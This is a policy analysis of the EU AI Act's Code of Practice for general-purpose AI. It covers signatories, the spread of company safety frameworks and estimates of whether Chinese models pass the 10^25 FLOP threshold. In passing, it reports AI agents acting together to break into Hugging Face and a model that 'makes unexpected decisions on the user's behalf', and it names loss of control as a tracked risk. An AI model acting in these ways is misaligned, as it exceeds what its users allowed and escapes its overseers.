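Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The company also said that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). According to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), Meta said it would find its own way to comply with the law.

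The Commission held that Meta was still bound by the Act and would have to show compliance by other means. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in the working group that shaped the Code, defended it in more conciliatory terms in TechInformed, calling it a "best effort starting point" that reflected a consensus reached under time pressure and would have to evolve.

Meta's complaint about scope has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention the framework or the model report. But the article is so general that any practical guidance has to add detail. A measure goes beyond the Act if a company could comply with Article 55 without it, and only the Court of Justice could settle authoritatively whether that is the case.

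The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to assess, because the Commission presents greater certainty as a main reason to sign. Signatories know better than Meta what officials will look for, but signing would not have removed all the uncertainty, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Non-signatories now have one less reason to worry, because the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity".

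None of Meta's reported objections concerned the 10^25 line. Meta has trained models above the line since at least 2024. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The delay until August 2027 applies to that model but not to those Meta has released since August 2025.

By September 2026, Meta was still missing from the Commission's list and had moved on to a new family of models called Muse. It released the first, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the model's parameters. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish that model's parameters. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and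 legal work.

In October, it was unknown whether Meta would publish Muse Wonder's parameters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, that decision would determine what the company must do under the AI Act. This is true only if the model does not pose systemic risk, because the open-source exemptions do not cover models that do. A model that performs as well as the leading ones almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the Act presumes that models above that threshold pose systemic risk. Unless Meta successfully contested that presumption, it would have to give the Commission full documentation whether or not it published the parameters.

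Meta still operates in Europe and is still talking to the Commission. On 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent, according to the Cyprus News Agency report *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026).

Meta has also signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which helps companies comply with the Act's rules on marking and labelling AI output. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in the section for providers. Meta evidently does not reject voluntary EU codes on principle, which suggests that in 2025 it objected to the contents of the general-purpose AI Code, although its attitude to Brussels may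 also have softened over the following year. The marking rules apply to AI systems regardless of how much compute went into the underlying model, so this signature has no bearing on the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### xAI's single chapter

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter in time for the first list and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. The Commission allows companies to choose chapters in this way, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the duties which that chapter covers. xAI therefore counts as a signatory for Article 55 and is in the same position as Meta for Article 53.

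xAI must therefore prove by other means that its documentation, its information for companies building on its models and its copyright policy are adequate. It may use its own formats and methods instead of the Code's, but it has to explain why they are good enough. On copyright, for example, it would have to show how it recognises when a publisher has reserved its rights, and what it does with that publisher's material. Signing makes no difference to the public summary of training content, which xAI, Meta and full signatories all owe.

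xAI accepted the only chapter that depends on the 10^25 line. Partial adherence has thus left the duties for the most powerful models intact and removed the parts on paperwork and copyright, the subject on which Google also had reservations. For the spread of safety duties, xAI's signature counts for as much as a full one, provided that the company does what the chapter requires.

Changes of ownership have made it less clear who is responsible for that promise. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, but in September the European Commission still named xAI as the signatory and mentioned no successor. The legal duties fall on whichever company places the model on the EU market under its own name, whether or not that company is on the list of signatories. If SpaceX became the provider, it would automatically take on the duties of Articles 53 and 55. It is uncertain whether it would also take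 on xAI's voluntary commitment, because the Commission's published answers about signing do not cover a change of owner.

### Has the Commission treated non-signatories differently?

The Commission warned that companies outside the Code might face more questions. Its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, offer a limited test of whether they did. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name, had received requests. She said others had received none because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months.

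Virkkunen's explanation is compatible with lighter treatment for signatories, since the Taskforce gave them regular contact with the AI Office. But companies that did not sign could also have close contact with the office, through the compliance dialogues it held during the first year. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Those criteria concern conduct, so they could apply to a signatory as easily as to a non-signatory.

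The two recipients known by name, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both full signatories. Both had recently had serious security incidents and would probably have faced questions anyway, so the requests do not show that the Commission is harder on signatories. Meta may have received a request too. Euractiv asked Meta, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

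The Commission has said it will scrutinize non-signatories more closely, but no public case yet confirms that it does. A fair test would compare how many questions it asks Meta, and how detailed they are, with what it asks a signatory that has similar models and a similar safety record. Outsiders cannot make that comparison without the recipients' names and the full text of the requests. If the extra scrutiny turns out to be mild, other companies will have less reason to sign the Code or stay in it, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold will still apply to their models in Europe.

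## Do US signatories follow the Code outside Europe?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have each published a framework for handling severe AI risks, and none limits its main framework to European users. Most of these frameworks are older than the Code, so their worldwide reach is not in itself an effect of EU law. Several of the companies have since revised their frameworks to match the Code more closely, and Microsoft cites the Code as a reason. The 10^25 FLOP threshold has had less influence. It helps determine which models OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks cover, but at all six companies the safeguards depend mainly on what a model can do in tests.

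| Company | Framework before the Code? | Changed to match the Code? | Markets covered | What triggers the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2023 | Yes, through an added compliance document | A worldwide policy, plus one document for the EU and California | Tested capabilities in its own policy; legal definitions, including 10^25, in the compliance document |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2023 | Probably, through an added compliance document | A worldwide policy, plus one document for California and other legal requirements | Tested capabilities |
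| Google | Yes, since May 2024 | Probably, judging by the wording | One framework for all markets | Tested capabilities |
| Microsoft | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes, by its own account | One framework for all markets | Legal definitions, including 10^25, for initial tests; tested capabilities after that |
| Amazon | Yes, since February 2025 | No evidence of it | One framework for all markets | Tested capabilities |
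| xAI | Only a draft | Unclear | One framework for all markets | Benchmark results |

### Companies with a separate compliance document

OpenAI's own policy on serious risks is its Preparedness Framework, under which it tests models for dangerous capabilities and matches safeguards to the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office under the Code. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework, unlike the new document, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

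The governance framework covers models that pose systemic risk under EU law and "frontier models" under California law, which start at 10^26 FLOP. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The governance framework would apply if OpenAI sold the model in Europe. It would not apply if OpenAI released the model only in the United States, because the model would fall below California's threshold and outside the EU Act. The Preparedness Framework might still apply, depending on the model's capabilities. American users therefore benefit from the EU threshold only when they use a model that OpenAI also sells in Europe.

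OpenAI limits some of its procedures to the EU. It promises to update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU Act. OpenAI Ireland is the legal provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. But OpenAI's test results apply to the same model in every market.

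Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and in December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic applies this framework to its "frontier models" without specifying a market.

Anthropic's compliance framework now covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic says it also studies other risks, including cybersecurity, outside the policy's thresholds.

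### Companies with a single framework

Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Under the current version (2026), Google assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It compares the model with "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google uses no compute threshold and may also test a model that is not at the frontier if its capabilities have improved enough.

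Google never mentions the Code in this framework, but some of the language is very close to the EU's. The glossary defines frontier models as having "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities", both terms from the Act. Google promises an early review if its adherence to the framework has been "materially undermined", a phrase OpenAI also uses to describe when it will update its reports under the EU rules.

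The timing of Google's changes is also consistent with the Code having influenced them. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments now included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies decide whether to proceed with a model based on such a determination. In April 2026 Google added a paragraph stating that it allocates responsibility for risk across all levels of the organisation, much as Measure 8.1 requires.

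Google probably revised its worldwide framework with the Code in mind, though California's law took effect between the two revisions and may also have influenced them. The framework only partly matches the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the duty in Measure 8.1 into four roles: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Google's published paragraph does not assign these roles to anyone, though Google may do so in documents that only the AI Office sees.

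In the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft describes the February 2026 revision as following the completion of the Code and of the California and New York laws. It added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it tracks and aligned the framework's scope with those regulations.

As a result, Microsoft now runs initial benchmark tests on any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, and repeats them at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it further and rates its risk from low to critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before release. The 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore helps select models for the initial tests, while later steps depend on measured capability. As with OpenAI, a model that Microsoft never offered in Europe would not meet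 the EU criterion for testing.

A footnote in Microsoft's framework extends the initial tests to models that the company has fine-tuned with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If another company trained the original and Microsoft does not know how much compute that took, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission's 2025 guidelines contain the same fraction and the same fallback. Although it applies only to a special case, this rule is the clearest trace of the EU's number in any of the six companies' worldwide policies, because Microsoft does not limit it to models for the European market.

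Amazon and xAI provide less evidence. Amazon presents its framework as fulfilling an international pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024, and commits to keeping its models from exposing "critical capabilities" that could create severe risks. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it describes testing its Nova models against the thresholds for those capabilities. Amazon's framework dates from February 2025, so it cannot be a response to the final Code. xAI issued a draft framework the same month and a full version on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after the Commission listed it as a signatory. At most, the Code prompted xAI to finish a document it had already started.

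### How the companies describe the Code's influence

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which says the company has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". Most of the evidence it gives is of practices OpenAI already had. The company had tested models before release for years, published a "system card" describing the model and its risks with each major release, and brought in outside experts through its Red Teaming Network. It also cites its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. The main new item is the governance framework, which OpenAI describes as building on the Preparedness Framework and explaining how its practices "align with" legal requirements.

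OpenAI does not identify any safety test or safeguard that it introduced because of the Code. It does say that it is extending its marking of AI output to more media, including text, under the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

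Both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that influence also ran from the companies to Brussels. OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* credits the company's safety work with helping to inform a workable Code "based on industry best practices". When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it said the frameworks required by the Code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". Companies have an interest in presenting new law as something they already do, but the timing supports their main point, since Anthropic's policy came out almost two years before the final Code.

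None of the other five has published anything as detailed as OpenAI's July statement. Microsoft's change log comes closest and is more useful as evidence, because it links specific edits to new rules. Anthropic relates its practices to the Seoul pledge and a G7 code of conduct on its Transparency Hub, where it also cites California's law as a reason for its compliance framework.

### What outsiders can check

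The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories send the office their full frameworks and model reports but need only publish summaries, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on drafts of the Code. Reports of serious incidents go to the Commission and national authorities.

OpenAI publishes its governance framework as the summary and puts details of its model assessments in system cards. It also posts the summaries of training content that Article 53 requires. Customers have to request its EU model documentation through a form, which OpenAI describes on its EU AI Act help page as a service for EU customers. OpenAI may therefore be limiting this documentation to Europe.

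Because the full reports are confidential, nobody outside the Commission can score companies properly against the Code. The closest public comparison is a set of tables from late 2025, including the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), that put measures from the Code next to passages from company frameworks. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute used their voluntary policies because neither had yet published its compliance document. The tables can show whether a company has promised something similar to what the Code requires, but not whether it does what it promised.

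A company's practice can differ from its commitments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. The group argued that OpenAI might have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

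Even the AI Office may see too little of how companies reach their safety claims. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a company has to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could therefore both report that they had evaluated a model for cyberattack risk after doing very different amounts of work. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

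### What companies already did

The most direct study of the overlap between the Code and earlier practice is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which Lily Stelling and colleagues published in April 2025, before the Code was final. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and similar public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

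This suggests that the Code's drafters mostly wrote down things that several companies already claimed to do. It is weaker evidence that the companies already met the Code's standard. A passage could be relevant to a measure while promising much less than the measure required, and the researchers said they were not judging legal compliance. They also did not test whether the companies did what they wrote.

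An international pledge explains much of the overlap. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first versions that month, and Google revised its own. In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that it would continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. OpenAI therefore already had a rule for stopping development, one of the Code's central ideas, five months before the Code came out.

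Companies that have not signed the Code have also published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Five of them (Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and NVIDIA) were not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Mistral AI signed the Code but is not on METR's list, so signing had not led it to publish a comparable policy by December 2025. In its original 2024 study, METR found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

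American state law may be another cause. California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, but its law was itself partly based on existing practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. If OpenAI publishes a risk framework today, the reason could be its own earlier policy, the Seoul pledge, California's law or the EU Code, and it would probably have published one even if any one of these had been missing.

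### Looking for the Code's own effect

Isolating the Code's influence would require finding a practice that companies lacked before the Code, that no other rule or pledge required, and that companies then applied to users or releases outside the EU. Papadatos's article is a useful source of candidates because it lists the ways he thought the Code went beyond company practice in July 2025. He also expected the Code's influence to reach beyond Europe.

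The Code requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using outside testers, so the Code's contribution would be to make the practice obligatory. The companies' published texts are still less strict than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Google involves external experts "as needed", and Microsoft sometimes has third parties review its internal tests rather than run their own.

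The most ambitious promise on external evaluation has no visible connection to the Code. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would give outside evaluators desks, badges and access close to that of its own risk staff, and let them publish what they found. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of what Amodei described was already law in the EU and that he did not mention Europe. But Amodei offered more than European law demands, since Article 55 does not require companies to give outsiders desks. He said he was worried about groups of AI agents acting together, like those that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

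The Code requires signatories to file an initial incident report within two to fifteen days, depending on how serious the incident is. Few companies previously had a formal system for telling governments about accidents, so new reporting could be stronger evidence of the Code's influence, but California now requires incident reports too. A report to one regulator also does little for users elsewhere. OpenAI decides whether to report by checking each incident against the applicable laws, which is a sensible way to comply but does not extend European reporting to other countries.

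It is unclear whether the reporting duty has changed conduct even inside the EU. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

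Risk estimation is a less conspicuous candidate. The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Papadatos wrote that companies typically did not do this and instead compared test results with capability thresholds. OpenAI now says that it makes both estimates for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It says it does so "under" the governance framework, which suggests a legal motive. It has not included the estimates in that framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affect its decisions.

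The best candidate is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. It is one of the four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must address. In July 2025, Papadatos wrote that no company's framework covered all four comprehensively and that Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft listed manipulation in their frameworks.

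California's law probably doesn't explain why companies added harmful manipulation to the risks they cover, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By 23 July 2026, ten days before EU enforcement began, it had added harmful manipulation. Microsoft added the same category in the revision that it linked to the Code.

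These changes also apply outside Europe. Google assesses manipulation before a model's first general release, wherever that takes place, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic limits the manipulation category to European users. This is probably a small Brussels effect on duties. The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not spread with them, since Google and Anthropic do not tie the category to any amount of compute.

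So far the companies have done more to name the risk than to manage it. Microsoft is still researching how to test for it and has set no thresholds. Google calls its threshold "exploratory". OpenAI says it is at an early stage and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. If that doesn't change, the Code will have added a risk to the companies' lists without much changing what users outside Europe encounter.

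### Would companies have kept these practices anyway?

Looking only for new practices could understate the Code's importance, because a law can also stop companies from abandoning what they already do. Anthropic made this argument about California's law, saying that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models become more capable or competition grows. Likewise, if a company would have stopped testing for some danger in 2027 but continues because of Article 55, the Code has changed its conduct, even though an observer would see no change.

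OpenAI's treatment of manipulation gives this argument some support. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025, but harmful manipulation appeared in the governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements in May 2026. The Code probably led OpenAI to restore a category it had chosen to drop. Anthropic's voluntary policy, which has a shorter list of thresholds, also supports the argument.

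Papadatos notes that companies under the Code still define their own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can keep the procedure and relax the standard. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, its framework lets it take into account that another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If competitors lowered their standards, Google could lower its own without breaking its framework.

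EU law can also enforce these practices only for models on the EU market. Elsewhere, a company could still switch off a separate filter or stop publishing reports. The strongest evidence for the lock-in argument would be a company that weakened a safeguard in the United States but kept it in Europe. That would show that EU law was preserving the safeguard in Europe but not in the United States.

OpenAI, at least, has asked for binding rules at home. In September 2026 it urged Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These requirements resemble OpenAI's existing duties in Europe, so this is the kind of lobbying Bradford's theory predicts. But OpenAI asked for rules based on capability, which would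 not use the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

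## Do the line and the Code reach Chinese developers?

The 10^25 FLOP line applies equally to Chinese and American developers, and at least one current Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is almost certainly above it. The Code has had less reach, since no major Chinese developer has signed it. Most other recent open-weight Chinese models appear to be below the line, where the Act places few duties on developers who use a genuine open-source licence.

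The European Commission's September 2026 list of the Code's signatories does not include Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance or Huawei. None of these companies has signed even one chapter, whereas xAI has signed one.

Chinese model developers also stayed out of the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, at least at first. About 190 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, and the only Chinese company named among them was the computer maker Lenovo, according to Zhang Ying's article *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

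### Which Chinese models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, so the rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. The model that made DeepSeek famous was therefore never close to the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

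The table applies the same arithmetic to later models. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) give both parameters and tokens. For Qwen, the active parameters come from *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and the size of Qwen3's training set comes second-hand from *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* give those models' active parameters. Where the table has no token count, the last column shows how many training tokens it would take to reach the line.

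| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | about 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 76 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 trillion |
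| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | – | probably below 10^25 | 42 trillion |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 billion | – | almost certainly below 10^25 | 98 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | – | almost certainly above 10^25 | 16 trillion |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, is the clearest case. Training it on the same number of tokens as K2 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before fine-tuning. Training it on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. K3 could be below the threshold only if Moonshot trained this much larger model on no more data than K2 and then did very little fine-tuning.

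The formula's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below the line, which is too close to settle whether the model crosses it. About one trillion more tokens would close the gap. But the formula omits some of the compute for processing long texts, and DeepSeek gradually lengthened its training sequences to a million tokens. It also omits the compute used after the main training run, when DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains and used them to teach the final one. According to the Act's preamble, cumulative compute includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. With the omitted compute included, V4-Pro is probably above 10^25 FLOP.

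No evidence suggests that DeepSeek chose the size of its 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP run to stay under the European threshold. A company with that aim would have left more room for the later stages of training, and limits on its supply of chips are a simpler explanation.

GLM-5 would have needed more training text than Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro used to reach the line, which is possible but unlikely. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2, for which the GLM-5 figures are only a rough guide. The newest open Qwen model in the energy study, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next of August 2026, has 6 billion active parameters and would need 278 trillion training tokens to reach the line. Alibaba also sells Qwen models whose parameters it keeps private, and their training compute can't be inferred from the open releases.

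A few older Chinese models were already above the threshold. Around mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 models worldwide that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Four were Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5 × 10^25), Zhipu's GLM-4 (1.2 × 10^25) and GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25), and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10^25). None came from Baidu or Tencent. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance, also reached the threshold.

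These estimates vary in quality. For Doubao-pro, GLM-4 and Pangu Ultra, Epoch had figures for parameters and data. When developers disclose too little, Epoch sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the 10^25 threshold.

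Chinese developers have also become better at building capable models with less computation. The base model of DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats that of the earlier V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own tests, with about a third as many active parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, reports that K3 has about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency. By that measure, Moonshot could now match K2 with roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold.

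Moonshot nevertheless used its gains to make K3 bigger. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, describes how open-model developers progressed quickly over two years on reinforcement learning and on computation at the time of use, while most models stayed at around a trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion. If other Chinese developers follow Moonshot, more of them will cross the 10^25 FLOP line.

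### The 70-billion-parameter mistake

In its article, Huxiu wrongly tells Chinese readers that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a model of about 70 billion parameters or more, and that frontier models of this size therefore carry the full systemic-risk duties. A company that relied on this could badly misjudge its obligations.

A model's parameter count alone does not determine whether it reaches 10^25 FLOP, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. A dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens. Qwen-2.5 72B did not reach it. Parameter count is a worse guide for mixture-of-experts models, because companies usually advertise the total, which includes parameters not used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model but used a third of the threshold compute, and Qwen3-235B has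 more than three times as many but used about half.

The gap between size and compute may widen further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stores 196 billion of its parameters in lookup tables and retrieves a few entries for each short sequence of tokens. These parameters add a great deal to the model's size but very little to the computation.

### How the Act treats open weights

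Many of the Chinese models in use in Europe are open-weight, so the Act's open-source exemptions from documentation and from appointing an EU representative matter more to their developers than to most American signatories. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its parameters, architecture and usage information.

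An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act's preamble explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Anyone can download Qwen3's parameters, but a newspaper publisher could not tell from them whether Alibaba had used its articles.

The exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. Openness helps outside researchers study a model, but it does not oblige the developer to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon. It also removes some of the developer's control, because a company that finds a dangerous fault can change or switch off a hosted model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to the Act's preamble, compliance measures may be harder to take after an open release, so the Commission should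 hear about such models early.

Developers can give early notice because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, they have to allocate computing capacity before training. If Moonshot planned to place K3 on the EU market, its two-week notification period probably began well before the launch. The Act does not require the Commission to publish notifications, although Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models.

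"Open weight" is also a broader category than "open source", and the software developer Simon Willison notes in a blog post that Moonshot consistently avoids calling K3 open source (Willison 2026). Under the K3 licence he quotes, a business that sells access to hosted models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses. K3 would therefore probably not qualify for the exemptions even if Moonshot had trained it with a tenth of the compute.

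A developer that runs its own chatbot has further duties. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a company offering both a model and a system built on it must meet the requirements for each. Moonshot offers K3 through its own website and apps as well as for download. Even under an open-source licence, it would have had to tell European users of those apps that they are dealing with AI. A later section covers who is responsible for an open-weight model after another company modifies it.

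### The authorised representative

Article 54 of the Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative by written mandate, unless they qualify for the open-source exemptions. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and gives the AI Office information on reasoned request. The office can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.

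If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. A Chinese developer that appointed a representative and then ignored its own duties under the Act would therefore risk having the representative report it.

A company's obligation can differ between its models. If DeepSeek's licence qualifies as open source, the company would need no representative for V4-Flash, which is at a quarter of the threshold, but would need one for V4-Pro if the Commission's count put that model above 10^25 FLOP. Whether DeepSeek must have a legal presence in Europe could therefore depend on the 3 percent gap between the rough estimate and the threshold.

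Article 54 does not require companies to announce who their representative is, so the lack of a press release from Moonshot or Alibaba is no evidence that the company has not appointed one.

### Complying without a signature

Signing the Code is optional, so Chinese developers' absence from the list of signatories does not prove that they are breaking the law. The best public test of their compliance is the summary of training content, which even open-source providers must publish. DeepSeek-V3 is covered by the extension that gives older models until August 2027 to comply, but DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 are not.

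DeepSeek's technical report on V4 mentions web pages, code, mathematical content and long documents in the training data, with particular emphasis on scientific papers. This is useful to an engineer, but it does not replace a completed AI Office template, which calls for more detail, including the main datasets and the internet domains from which the developer took the most content. A publisher could not use DeepSeek's description to find out whether its site was among the sources.

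Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 similarly gives much detail about performance and little about the matters that Article 55 covers. It reports results on dozens of benchmarks for coding, office work, reasoning and vision, but none tests whether K3 could assist with weapons, deceive people on a large scale or escape control. Moonshot does warn that the model can be too proactive and "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". The company may have run safety tests that it left out of a product launch, and Article 55 does not require it to publish them. Still, nothing in the announcement suggests that the European duties affected the release.

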